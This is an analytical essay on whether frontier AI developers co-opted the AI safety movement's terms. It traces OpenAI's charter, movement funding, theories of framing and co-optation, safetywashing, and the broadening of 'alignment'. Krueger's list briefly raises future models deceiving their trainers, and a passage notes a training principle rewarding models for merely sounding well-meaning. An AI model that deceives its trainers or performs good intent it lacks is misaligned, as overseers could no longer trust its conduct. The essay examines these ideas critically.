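# How frontier AI companies adopted the vocabulary of AI safety, and whether they captured it

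## The movement, the companies and the idea of a frame

In 2018 OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT, published a charter with a section headed "Long-term safety". The company's goal was artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It worried that the last stretch of work on AGI would become a race with no time for precautions, so it promised that if "a value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The charter gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as what might be a typical trigger.

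That way of talking came from outside the software industry, from a small movement of researchers, donors and forum writers who had argued since the early 2000s that advanced AI could end in disaster, possibly in human extinction. OpenAI adopted the movement's vocabulary and, with it, a duty to stand aside. The new principles it published in April 2026 leave out that promise, according to index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*, though the old charter was still on the company's website in June.

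From 2023 on, many more of the movement's words ("frontier AI", "responsible scaling", "catastrophic risk", "AI safety", "alignment") appeared in company policies, in promises to governments and then in law. One interpretation is that the movement won, because it got the most powerful companies in the field to describe the problem its way. Another is that the companies captured the words and weakened their meaning. Sociologists would call this co-optation, in which a stronger institution absorbs a movement's people or language and weakens its demands. Some people think it is a mistake to ask which side prevailed, since the movement and the companies were never quite separate.

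*Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, covers 101 definitions across 69 terms for advanced AI. It explains that a legislature's choice among them matters to lawyers because a statute's definitions determine whom it binds. A poorly chosen definition can quickly become outdated. In the 1990s, the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers" and set the threshold at 195 million theoretical operations per second. Computers improved so fast that officials had to change the threshold six times within a decade.

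### The movement and the developers

The AI safety movement grew largely around web forums. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) calls it an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Its members drew on effective altruism, which asks how a person can do the most good with their money and career, and on longtermism, which gives great weight to people who will live in the far future. They also drew on the study of existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

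To explain how the community keeps itself going, Ahmed and colleagues looked at its forums and career advice, its forecasts of AI progress, its research papers and its prize competitions. They begin with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence* (the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on machines that outthink us) and settles on a career in reducing AI risk. The student then takes a job at a tech company building large language models, and spends the evenings reading forum papers on how to make them safer. Ahmed and colleagues describe this path as very real. Someone who follows it goes from the movement to an AI developer without changing sides. They argue that all these circles form one community, though people inside them disagree about a great deal, including whether anyone should be building AGI at all.

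The organisations were small, and much of their money came from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded by Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. In 2017 it granted $3.75 million over three years to MIRI, which did theoretical work on how to control machines smarter than people (*Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*). It also granted $1,995,425 to Bostrom's group at Oxford (*Future of Humanity Institute — General Support*, 2017) and $403,890 to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which supported an academic centre at Berkeley, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (*Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Core Support and CHAI Collaboration*, 2017). In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried added a large new source of money, the FTX Future Fund, which dissolved later that year as his exchange went bankrupt.

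Many people who worry about AI do not belong to this movement. Researchers and activists who use the label "AI ethics" concentrate on harms AI systems already cause, and commentators often present the two groups as opponents.

The developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have the closest ties to the movement, though Meta, Microsoft and others have signed some of the same promises. People in the movement usually call these companies "labs". Some now want to drop the word because it makes businesses with lobbyists, hundreds of millions of users and tens of billions of dollars in investment sound like harmless groups of scientists. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did all begin as research organisations, which helps explain the term.

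### A shared origin

DeepMind came first. On Halloween 2009, Shane Legg lectured on "Machine Super Intelligence" to about fifty people at a London meeting of UKH+, a transhumanist group. *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (Wood, 2009) reported that his last slide set out a vision of the early 2020s, which he called the "Halloween Scenario". Legg met Demis Hassabis that year, and in 2010 they founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman. According to TIME, Legg has since led the company's AGI technical safety team, which works on making powerful systems behave as their creators intend. The founders' mission for the company was to develop AGI and use it to solve humanity's problems, so the evidence for a safety motive at the start mostly concerns Legg.

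Peter Thiel, DeepMind's first big backer, put in £1.4 million of the first £2 million, according to *DeepMind and Google* in 1843 magazine. In 2009 he had told the Singularity Summit, a conference on the idea that machine intelligence will one day surpass our own, that the thing to fear was that it would take too long to arrive. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who became one of the movement's main donors, invested later, and his fund ended up with about 1% of the company. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for $600 million.

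OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit. In its launch statement, OpenAI (2015) warned that human-level AI could do enormous damage "if built or used incorrectly", and argued that a leading research institution should put a good outcome for everyone above its own interest. On OpenAI's website in 2026, the statement reads that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, copied the press release on launch day for the Future of Life Institute, a movement organisation, and that copy has "as is possible safely". The website version of this sentence leaves out safety as a limit on how widely to share AI. The edit could date from launch week or from years later.

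OpenAI was blunter on an early mission page, written when it had 60 full-time staff, which said its mission was "to build safe AGI" and to spread the benefits widely. Gioino (2026) reported in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that the company kept revising the statement and dropped "safely" when it restructured into a for-profit business.

The movement also funded OpenAI. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017) announced a grant of $30 million over three years, nearly five times the MIRI, Oxford and Berkeley grants combined. In return, Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and, with one other member, began overseeing its safety and governance work. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research, which aims to get AI systems to do what people intend.

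Open Philanthropy was candid about its reasons. It had disagreed with OpenAI's original emphasis on distributing AI broadly, because some breakthroughs might have to stay secret, but it was "no longer aware of any clear disagreements". It thought that if transformative AI arrived within about twenty years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than groups that only worked on reducing risk. It also expected a link with a leading developer to give safety research more legitimacy. It disclosed that the OpenAI researchers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano advised Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

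It is hard to tell how much the board seat achieved. An anonymous commenter in the forum thread *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* wrote that Karnofsky had encouraged the leadership to spend time on safety and governance. The commenter also rejected the idea that OpenAI might not have existed without the grant. The second point is easy to accept, because OpenAI's backers had pledged $1 billion at its launch, well over a year before the grant, though its founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of that in the first few years.

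Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI, where he had been vice-president of research and she vice-president of safety and policy, to found Anthropic. At least nine other OpenAI employees joined them, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021). In its first funding announcement, Anthropic (2021) called itself "an AI safety and research company". Tallinn led the round, and Moskovitz took part alongside investors from outside the movement, such as the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Bankman-Fried led the next round, which raised $580 million in 2022, the same year that the Future Fund was paying for movement projects.

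People moved in both directions between the movement and the companies. Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. Karnofsky, by then married to Daniela Amodei, joined Anthropic in 2025.

### Frames

A company can use a movement's word without adopting the view of the world that came with it. Sociologists of social movements call such a view a frame. *Framing Processes and Social Movements* (Benford and Snow, 2000) starts with Erving Goffman's definition of a frame as a scheme of interpretation that lets people "locate, perceive, identify, and label" what happens around them. A movement's frame simplifies the world in a way intended to win supporters, reassure bystanders and discourage opponents.

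The diagnostic part of a frame names the problem and assigns blame. In AI safety, the diagnosis is roughly that machines more capable than people may escape human control, and that companies racing one another make this more likely. The prognostic part proposes a remedy, such as halting the largest training runs until someone knows how to control the resulting systems. Benford and Snow add a motivational part, the call to join in.

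People can agree that something is a problem and still disagree about its cause or what to do about it. In the American movement against the death penalty, abolitionists wanted to end executions altogether while litigators worked to save their clients one at a time. The nuclear disarmament groups of the 1980s fought bitterly over whether to blame runaway technology, the defence industry, capitalism or one of the superpowers. AI safety is similarly split between people who want developers to stop and people who join a developer in order to build carefully. OpenAI took the second course in its charter. It more or less shared the movement's diagnosis that AGI could be dangerous, but chose a remedy that suits a company, concluding that it had to be at the cutting edge itself because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient".

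Movements also adjust their frames to win allies. Snow, Burke Rochford and colleagues (1986) explained how in *Frame Alignment Processes, Micromobilization, and Movement Participation*, drawing on fieldwork in two religious movements, the peace movement and several neighbourhood campaigns. Two of the processes they named matter most for AI.

Frame bridging links two compatible frames that had no organised connection before. A campaigner who warns that a chatbot could help a terrorist make a pathogen links the fear of AI disaster to the much older fear of biological weapons.

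Frame extension means widening a movement's frame to include issues its potential supporters already care about. The Future of Life Institute, which started in 2014 with a focus on extreme, large-scale risks, did this in March 2026 when it partnered with Florida's state agencies to protect families from harmful AI companion apps. But Benford and Snow cite cases in which frame extension set off quarrels within a movement over purity and turf.

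The theory is about movements that seek supporters, and a company that adopts a movement's language may have quite different aims. But the theory helps explain why activists would welcome the company. Benford and Snow note that peace groups put former defence officials on stage because the speakers' standing made the claims easier to believe. When the head of an AI company warns about AI, the movement gains credibility in a similar way.

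### Main events, 2023 to 2026

- **February 2023.** In OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, the company calls for public standards on when a developer should stop a training run.
- **March 2023.** The Future of Life Institute publishes an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4.
- **May 2023.** The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic sign a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI.
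- **July 2023.** Seven companies make voluntary commitments at the White House. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Frontier Model Forum.
- **September 2023.** Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy.
- **November 2023.** The British government holds the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, with "frontier AI" as its subject.
- **December 2023.** OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework.
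- **May 2024.** Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework. Sixteen companies sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul.
- **August 2024.** The European Union's AI Act enters into force.
- **September 2024.** Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoes SB 1047, a bill on AI safety.
- **February 2025.** Britain renames its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.
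- **July 2025.** The EU publishes its code of practice for general-purpose AI.
- **September 2025.** Newsom signs SB 53, California's law on frontier AI.
- **October 2025.** OpenAI completes its restructuring.
- **December 2025.** New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signs the RAISE Act.
- **February 2026.** Anthropic removes the unilateral pause commitment from its Responsible Scaling Policy.
- **April 2026.** OpenAI publishes the principles that omit its 2018 promise to stop competing.

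## What co-optation means and how to test for it

The sociologist Philip Selznick gave co-optation its modern meaning in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949). He defined it as bringing new people into an organisation's leadership or policy-making to avert a threat to its stability or existence. His example was the Tennessee Valley Authority, which Congress set up in 1933 to control floods, generate cheap electricity and improve farming in a poor part of the American South. Local interests could have made the agency's work very difficult, so it handed much of its farm programme to the region's agricultural colleges. These had close ties to the American Farm Bureau Federation, a lobby that mostly represented better-off farmers.

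Under this definition, motive matters. A company that hires a critic because she is good at her job has not co-opted her, though from outside the hire looks the same as co-optation.

Selznick also distinguished between newcomers who get real power and newcomers who only share the blame for other people's decisions. The farm interests got real power, and under their influence the agency gave up its plan to keep wide strips of public land around its reservoirs and sided with the Farm Bureau against other New Deal agencies. In a talk some fifty years later, reprinted as *On Sustaining Research Agendas* (2015), Selznick still warned that co-optation can compromise too many of an organisation's own goals. An organisation that absorbs its critics may be changed by them. Open Philanthropy hoped for something like this from the board seat that came with its grant to OpenAI.

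William Gamson, another sociologist, approached the subject from the challengers' side. *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975) follows 53 American groups active between 1800 and 1945, a large share of them trade unions. According to Giugni's *The outcomes of social movements* (1994), Gamson judged each group's success by whether its opponents came to accept it as a legitimate voice for the people it claimed to represent, and whether those people gained new advantages during or soon after the challenge. Together, these two measures give four possible outcomes.

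| | New advantages | No new advantages |
|---|---|---|
| **Opponents accept the group** | Full response | Co-optation |
| **Opponents do not accept the group** | Preemption | Collapse |

A group has been co-opted when it wins recognition from the authorities but the people it speaks for get nothing new. If those people get what they wanted while the authorities go on ignoring the group, that is preemption. Developers have recognized parts of the AI safety movement since at least 2017, when Holden Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board, so the dispute is mostly about whether the movement gained anything else.

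The AI safety movement's gains are hard to measure. Union members can look at their wages, but the safety movement claims to act for everyone, including people not yet born, and the advantage it seeks is avoiding a disaster. Nobody can count disasters that never happened, so the practical measure is whether companies and governments did the specific things the movement asked for.

Even then, the movement may not deserve the credit. Giugni notes that Gamson's statistical work analysed the two measures separately and barely used the four outcomes, and that critics attacked the way the book assigned causes. Zelditch objected that a group's fate depends on outside forces as well as on its own tactics. Goldstone reanalysed the data and found that organisation and tactics had no effect, and that national crises explained success better. Other reanalyses mostly supported Gamson. Still, ChatGPT could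 plausibly have frightened legislators into writing rules for AI in 2023 without a movement to prompt them.

In one of the more favorable reanalyses, Steedly and Foley found that the best predictor of a group's success was that it did not try to displace its opponents. By that logic, asking developers to test their models was always more likely to succeed than demanding that they stop building them, so success with the milder request is weaker evidence of the movement's power than it looks.

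### Taking over a movement's words

Selznick and Gamson were mainly interested in people and policies. Later sociologists paid more attention to language.

Coy and Hedeen (2005), in *A Stage Model of Social Movement Co-optation*, studied community mediation, in which trained volunteers help people settle disputes without a judge. The American movement began in the late 1970s because its founders considered the courts expensive, slow and unresponsive, and cared about social justice and local control over how people resolve conflicts. Over the next 25 years, the mediators worked more and more closely with the courts they had set out to replace. Coy and Hedeen divide co-optation into four stages, during which the stronger institution appropriates the movement's language, among other things. A court can use "mediation" to mean a cheap way to clear its backlog and leave out local control. Since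 the process has stages, a movement can be partly co-opted, and it may keep some of its programme after losing control of its vocabulary.

Opponents can also co-opt a movement's discourse from outside, without absorbing any of its members. Burke and Bernstein (2014), in *How the Right Usurped the Queer Agenda*, studied Vermont, where conservatives who opposed gay rights took up arguments from queer politics, the more radical wing of the movement. They define this kind of co-optation as adopting some of the content of a movement's discourse "while subverting its intent". They found that queer positions became harder to defend once opponents were using them, and that the arguments then faded from both the mainstream press and the gay and lesbian press. They reject the explanation that moderate activists had silenced the radicals. Their study suggests checking in other cases whether a movement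 has stopped using its own words.

The Vermont conservatives were plainly opponents. It is much less clear that AI developers are opponents of the AI safety movement, since some of its members founded these companies and others work at them. Motive is therefore a poor basis for a definition. *Nothing is as it Seems*, an article about anti-feminist and anti-queer politics, does rely on motive, introducing the term "discourse capture" for a deliberate, large-scale and undercover takeover of progressive language. It would be very hard to show that this happened to "AI safety" without internal evidence such as a leaked memo.

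Scholars also disagree about whether sociologists should use the word co-optation at all. In *The inner struggle*, Guevara Fino (2025) describes some who think it leads to murky disputes about authenticity, in which academics morally judge activists in terms that have little to do with how the activists experience politics, though Guevara Fino thinks the moral questions are worth keeping. Their objection has some force in AI, where a person may join a developer because she believes what the movement taught her. An outsider has no good way to tell whether the company has absorbed her or she is carrying out her plan. It is easier to find out what happened to a word and to the promises attached to it.

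### Four things that look similar

Adoption means only that an outsider uses a movement's word. A civil servant who writes "frontier AI" in a memo because everyone else in the office does has adopted the term. Adoption alone is not evidence of any particular motive or effect.

A movement can gain as little from an honest compromise as from co-optation. The difference is that in a compromise, both sides know what they have given up and neither can change the terms alone. Someone who wants AI developers to halt, for example, might settle for a developer's promise to halt under stated conditions. If the developer later changes those conditions by itself, the compromise starts to look like co-optation.

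The psychologist Nick Haslam coined the term "concept creep" for the way words for harm, such as "trauma" and "bullying", spread to milder cases and to new kinds of cases. This can happen without anyone planning it, and it does not always suit the powerful. If "safety" covers discrimination as well as extinction, a company that takes the word seriously has more to do.

Regulatory capture, unlike the capture of a word, happens when the agency that is supposed to police an industry comes to serve it. A captured regulator can be strict, although people often assume it will be lax. Large firms sometimes welcome strict rules because smaller rivals cannot afford to follow them. The AI safety movement could therefore get exactly the law it asked for, and a critic could still reasonably call the result regulatory capture.

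### The origin of "safetywashing"

The movement calls insincere talk about safety "safetywashing". Scholl (2022) proposed the term, by analogy with "greenwashing", in *Safetywashing*, a short post on LessWrong, one of the movement's main forums. The post begins with a two-acre butterfly preserve in southern California. Its owner, the oil company Chevron, spends little on its upkeep and many millions on television advertisements about it. Scholl expected that as AI alignment attracted more money and attention, more people would be tempted to present their projects as more helpful to alignment than they were. Scholl's example was a new company that planned to train AI models to operate every piece of software with a programming interface, and described this as the "safest path to general intelligence". Scholl guessed that the project would do harm, but admitted to knowing only what was on the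 company's website.

Scholl may not have been the first to use the word. A commenter who worked in AI ethics in 2018 remembered hearing it often that year, mostly on Twitter and perhaps Slack. Scholl had searched for the word before writing and found little. More than one person could easily have coined it independently; otherwise, the AI safety movement took it from AI ethics.

*Beware safety-washing* (Vaintrob, 2023), posted on the Effective Altruism Forum a few months later, makes much the same argument in more detail. Vaintrob noticed Scholl's post only after finishing a draft. A company safetywashes when it misleads people into thinking that its products are safe, or that safety is a high priority for it. For example, it might choose whichever approach to safety is most convenient, set up a safety team with little power and show it off to journalists, or say "safety" when it means that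 its chatbot is not hateful. Vaintrob worried that the word "safety" would lose its meaning, that people would go to work for harmful companies by mistake, and that companies would have no reason to work on safety if they could get credit for it without doing so.

Neither post settles whether safetywashing has to be deliberate, though "misleading" sounds deliberate. Scholl thought the clearest cases of greenwashing involve deception, but that some hotels that ask guests to reuse their towels sincerely care about water. Vaintrob pointed to a Forbes article that sorts people who engage in "AI ethics washing" into four groups: the ignorant, the well-meaning who let their standards slip, the spinners and the brazen liars. Only the spinners and the liars are clearly trying to mislead anyone.

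The best objection came from a reader who commented on Vaintrob's post that anyone can measure an oil company's emissions, but nobody knows the correct way to make AI safe. The reader described a researcher who takes AI risk seriously but finds the arguments for extinction risk flimsy, and who therefore works on the dangers of existing systems. This researcher is making AI safer but could still be accused of safetywashing. The word could become a "bludgeon" against anyone with a different theory of safety. Vaintrob largely agreed, but doubted that the right answers on climate or humane farming are as clear as the reader implied. Both liked the more specific phrase "existential safety".

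The objection seems right, and leaving intent out of the definition does not answer it. The simplest definition is that a company safetywashes when it presents its work as safer, or more useful for safety, than it is, whatever its intent. Someone must still judge how safe the work really is, so the charge is easiest to prove when a company fails by its own stated standard. Safetywashing can also happen without co-optation, because a company can exaggerate how safe its model is without changing what "safety" means.

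### Boundary objects

All these ideas assume that a word has a proper meaning that someone can take. The word may instead have been useful because people never agreed on what it meant.

A boundary object is vague enough for different groups to use in their own ways but stable enough for all of them to recognise. The sociologist Susan Leigh Star and the philosopher James Griesemer introduced the term in 1989 in a study of a natural history museum at Berkeley. Trappers, amateur collectors and university biologists all helped to build the museum's collection. They handled the same specimens and maps, though the trappers and biologists wanted quite different things from the animals.

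Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, applies this to "AI safety". The White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights (2022) treats safety as the prevention of unintended harm, including discrimination, when people use a system normally. California's SB 1047 was mainly about models that might cause mass casualties or enormous financial damage, so a model could pass either standard and fail the other. President Biden's executive order on AI put civil rights, lost jobs, biological weapons and foreign access to American computing power all under the heading of AI safety. Wang thinks this breadth lets groups that disagree work together. It also keeps the definition open to challenge. For example, in a speech in London, where she was attending the Bletchley Park summit, Kamala Harris asked whether explicit deepfakes from an abusive partner were not "existential" for the woman in them.

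On this account, the developers joined many people who were already using "safety" in different ways, so they didn't take the word from anyone. The account also supports the reverse accusation, because engineers had long used "safety" for keeping ordinary risks within acceptable limits, and by their standard the movement is the newcomer that tried to narrow the word. Wang still argues that terms like "catastrophic risk" can support versions of safety that mostly serve commercial and political interests, and can shut down a fuller debate.

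The two accounts predict different things. If a word is a boundary object, its several meanings should survive side by side, with no group able to impose its own, whereas if it has been captured, one group's meaning should push the others out, at least in the documents that have consequences. A word that starts as a boundary object can also be captured later, if one of the groups sharing it gets to write the official definition.

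### Fair trade coffee

Fair trade is a good test case for these definitions because its activists had a word, a label and rules behind the label. Van Dam (2025), in *Coffee*, traces how campaigns over coffee turned into certification, first at the Dutch organisation Max Havelaar and then internationally. Roasters that met the rules, including a minimum price for growers, could put the label on their packets. Van Dam calls certification the most visible part of fair trade and the part with the most economic impact, but notes the criticism that it brought a mainly economic way of thinking into a movement that had wanted to transform trade.

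Starbucks agreed to sell certified coffee in 2000, while activists were threatening protests outside its shops. Nestlé followed in 2005 with one certified brand in Britain. Activists argued over whether to welcome the multinationals. Large buyers meant more sales for poor farmers, but a company could now put the label on a small part of its range and benefit from the label's good reputation.

By Selznick's definition, a company that takes up its critics' cause to stop a protest is a fairly clear case of co-optation. The case is harder to place in Gamson's table. The corporations accepted the movement, and farmers who sold on certified terms gained a guaranteed price, so the outcome falls somewhere between co-optation and full response. If Nestlé's customers took one brand as a sign of how the company bought all its coffee, that would be the equivalent of safetywashing. The label was also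 always something of a boundary object. An activist could see it as a step towards a different economy, a roaster saw it as a product line, and a shopper might just have wanted to feel better about buying coffee.

None of these definitions singles out the rules behind the label, where the damage was most likely to occur. When a movement's main tool is a label, a company can get easier rules without arguing with the movement's ideas, and the words on the packet could stay much the same. For most of two decades the Fair Trade minimum price for coffee hardly moved in dollars, so inflation steadily reduced its value to farmers. At the end of 2011 the American certifier, Fair Trade USA, left the international system and opened its coffee label to large estates, which the movement had kept out to protect small growers.

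A commenter on Vaintrob's post, who had written a report on fair trade, said that the involvement of big companies seemed to have weakened existing fair trade standards and produced many feeble rival schemes, and that flexible standards seemed especially easy to lower. The commenter took this as weak evidence for limiting AI developers' say in safety decisions, but thought that excluding them entirely would probably backfire.

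### Five tests

The definitions disagree about motive, and motives mostly can't be observed, so the five questions below rely on public evidence such as policies, laws, dates and earlier demands. They apply to one term at a time, since a company might capture "alignment" but not "catastrophic risk".

| Question | Suggests capture | Counts against capture |
|---|---|---|
| Does the word still name the same thing? | The dangers that the movement used it for have dropped out, or milder ones have crowded them out. | Those dangers are still central, even if the word now covers others. |
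| Does using it bind the user to anything costly? | The user does only what it would have done anyway, or only its rivals pay. | The user delays a product, spends money or gives up control because of it. |
| Who can change its meaning? | The company can, alone and whenever it likes. | An outside body decides, or several groups go on contesting it. |
| Does the user keep it when it becomes a liability? | The user drops the word and its duties once they cost sales, investment or political favour. | The user keeps the duties and accepts the loss. |
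| Did the movement gain what it asked for? | It got meetings, jobs and praise, but not its demands. | It got specific things that it had asked for in advance. |

The fair baseline for judging whether a term's meaning has changed is what the movement meant when it began promoting the term, even if engineers had used the same word differently for decades. A narrower meaning is not always a loss. A court cannot enforce a ban on "existential risk" until somebody defines the phrase. Any definition precise enough to enforce will leave out something the movement cared about, so it matters a good deal which cases the drafters left out.

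Cost is a useful check because calling a product safe is cheaper than making it safe. But the cost has to be measured against what the company would have done otherwise. Hotels that ask guests to reuse towels save water, but they also save on laundry, so the request may not show concern for the environment. Promises about the distant future are also hard to check this way, because the company may never have to keep them. The clause in OpenAI's charter about standing aside for a rival would have been extremely expensive to honour. OpenAI published it for about eight years and then removed it from its principles without ever having had to act on it, so the clause is little evidence of whether the company would have kept it.

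The question of who controls the meaning comes directly from fair trade. A developer that defines a term in its own policy can revise the definition at any time, while changing a definition in a statute takes a vote. Companies lobby legislatures, so they can capture statutory definitions too, but those changes happen in public and opponents get a chance to object.

Scholl suspected that Chevron would care less about butterflies if environmental regulations were less expensive. Nobody can run that experiment on purpose, but a similar one sometimes happens by accident when governments turn against a word they used to like. A government institute can drop "safety" from its name and keep running the same tests, and a company can keep "safety" on every page of its website after it has stopped doing anything about it. What an organization does is therefore better evidence of whether it has co-opted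 safety than whether it uses the word.

Gamson's question about gains is the hardest to answer fairly, because movements revise their demands. Activists who have spent years in meetings with a company may come to ask only for what it is likely to give, and count that as a victory. The best protection is to compare results with demands the movement published before the company responded. Even then, the movement had several sets of demands, so someone who wanted developers to stop and someone who wanted them to build carefully could agree on every fact about a safety policy and still disagree about whether the movement got what it asked for.

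## "AI safety" and "alignment": how the two words widened

OpenAI's 2018 charter discussed the risks of AGI under the heading "Long-term safety". OpenAI needed the adjective because "AI safety" by then covered much more than the risk of human extinction. In *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, David Krueger, a machine learning researcher and long-time member of the movement, argues that people worried about extinction adopted "AI safety" around 2015 to make their subject respectable, since the phrase also covered problems that were already taken seriously, like keeping self-driving cars from crashing.

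Krueger's example is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper whose authors included Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano. The paper defines its subject as "unintended and harmful behavior" that results from poor design, as quoted in *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025). That definition covers both a car that crashes and a machine that wipes out humanity.

The broader phrase, "AI safety", brought in people with no particular interest in extinction. Krueger was a founding research director of Britain's AI Safety Institute. Yarin Gal, who held the same post, described his field as AI safety but not as AI existential safety. Krueger says the movement had popularised "AI existential safety" to fight this dilution. Some members preferred the joking name "AI notkilleveryoneism", which could not be mistaken for work on cars. An older distinction, between "short-term" and "long-term"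 safety, assumed that the danger of extinction was distant, which Krueger never believed.

Krueger's account is one participant's memory, and the claim about motive is an opinion. Harding and Kirk-Giannini collect documents that only partly fit it, and they find that the narrow sense is as old as the phrase and has remained in use. In 2021 a group from Berkeley, Google and OpenAI defined its field as making machine learning more beneficial, "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks". Harding and Kirk-Giannini explain this with a distinction from philosophy between a manifest concept, which people believe they are using, and an operative concept, which actually guides them. Many safety researchers would agree that their field is about preventing harm from AI, but would still treat work on bias or privacy as marginal to it.

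Widening the terms seems to have changed the movement's definitions more than its habits. When companies began using "safety" loosely, they could point to a loose definition that the movement's own researchers had written.

### "Alignment" after GPT-3

"Alignment" originally had a much narrower meaning. According to Krueger's post *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, the term's inventors wanted a name for the hard technical problem of making an AI system share your goals so fully that you could delegate to it and trust it not to act against you. Most AI researchers weren't working on this, and many thought it silly to say that a program had goals at all.

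The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment* quotes Christiano's 2018 definition of "intent alignment": "AI (A) is trying to do what Human (H) wants it to do." Because this definition depends on what the system is trying to do, an aligned system can still fail through incompetence, and high capability doesn't prevent a system from being badly misaligned.

The problem became practical with GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020. OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next word of text from the internet, so it did not follow instructions. A user who wanted the French for "apple" had to type a list of other fruits with their translations and let the model continue the pattern. GPT-3 could already translate, but it needed further training to do so on request.

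Developers trained the model using judgments of its answers. The model writes two answers to the same question, and a judge picks the better one. People judged ChatGPT's answers, while another AI judged those of Anthropic's Claude against a list of written principles. A separate model learns to predict the judge's choices, and the developer uses its predictions to train the original model. Researchers call the version with human judges reinforcement learning from human feedback. OpenAI and Anthropic used these methods to favour answers that were helpful, harmless and honest.

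People who worried about AI disaster helped invent this technique, which turned language models into products, so the movement can hardly say that somebody stole it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini credit it to a 2017 paper by Christiano and five others, including Amodei and DeepMind's Shane Legg.

But the method's success changed what "alignment" meant. Krueger says that AI researchers started to use the word to mean getting language models to do what we want, which is different from getting them to *want* to do what we want. The Gradient's essay goes further, arguing that alignment work often becomes "product development in disguise". It points out that companies were collecting human feedback in focus groups long before anyone trained a chatbot.

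The essay's author asked ChatGPT and Claude to describe a female Asian student whose name began with M. One produced "Mei Ling" and the other "Mei Chen", and both described her as shy, studious and diligent. A chatbot can learn to avoid slurs and still keep the stereotype. The author also noticed that one of Claude's training principles favored answers that *implied* that the system wanted only the good of humanity, which rewards a model for sounding well-intentioned. Two answers to one prompt are only anecdotal evidence, but the point about the principle doesn't depend on them. The author accepts that most people at these companies are sincere, but finds it "a bit too coincidental" that the main lines of alignment research are so useful for building better products.

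Soon after ChatGPT appeared, Christiano published a December 2022 post objecting to the broader use of "alignment", titled *AI alignment is distinct from its near-term applications*. He worried that people annoyed by cautious, inoffensive chatbots would turn against alignment itself.

Krueger lists five confusions that the loose use of "alignment" now causes:

- **Being aligned and knowing it.** Training an AI is a bit like training a dog with treats, and developers cannot inspect the goals that result. When a company calls its model aligned, it means that the model seems so to the company.
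- **Aligned and aligned enough.** No AI system has ever been perfectly aligned, and nobody knows how close to perfect it would have to be.
- **Intentions and values.** A translation app only has to do what its user intends. An agent that acts on its own for long periods needs to understand its user's values, because the user may not be able to take back control.
- **Today's methods and tomorrow's systems.** Techniques that work on current models may fail on much smarter ones, which could deceive their trainers and which other AIs may have built.
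- **Solving alignment and avoiding disaster.** An AI could be perfectly aligned with a company that cares only about profit, or with a small group planning a coup.

Krueger notes that each of these confusions makes the situation seem better than it is. One would expect that if companies had captured the word. But Krueger says that people in the movement also talk as if solving alignment were all that is needed, so they helped spread the most serious of the confusions. "Alignment" still covers the original problem, but a developer can now report progress on alignment without having worked on that problem.

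### Creep in two directions

*Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) applies Haslam's theory of concept creep to the word "safety". The theory describes how words for harm come to cover new kinds of harm, which Haslam called horizontal creep, and milder harms, which he called vertical creep. In the 1970s, for example, psychologists used "bullying" for deliberate, repeated aggression by children against weaker children. The word later spread horizontally to behavior in offices and on the internet, and vertically to acts that were unintended or happened only once.

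Fearnley and Habli, of the University of York, start from the definition that engineers use: a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Whether a system is safe depends on where and how people use it, and somebody has to judge which risks are acceptable.

They then find that "safety" crept horizontally towards social injustice. Britain's AI Safety Institute counted biased outputs and effects on democracy as relevant to safety, and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, included poor labour practices in the supply chain. The word also crept vertically, from death and severe trauma towards everyday emotional wellbeing, and some researchers proposed a mental health benchmark as part of safety testing.

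Fearnley and Habli attribute the widening of "safety" mostly to the technology. Designers of nuclear plant control systems had no reason to worry about emotional dependence, because those systems don't hold long conversations with lonely people. Fearnley and Habli decline to say whether the widening is good overall. It makes developers spell out which harms they have considered, but it also creates conflict among researchers and can make the field impossibly large. After the Bletchley Park summit, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched safety to "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti asked readers to imagine the American workplace safety regulator also having to prevent discrimination at work.

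Fearnley and Habli's other example of horizontal creep is existential risk. They treat the fear of extinction as a late addition to "safety", a word that used to be about burns, crashes and pollution. The movement would call extinction the original subject and bias the addition, so who diluted the word depends on which meaning you start from.

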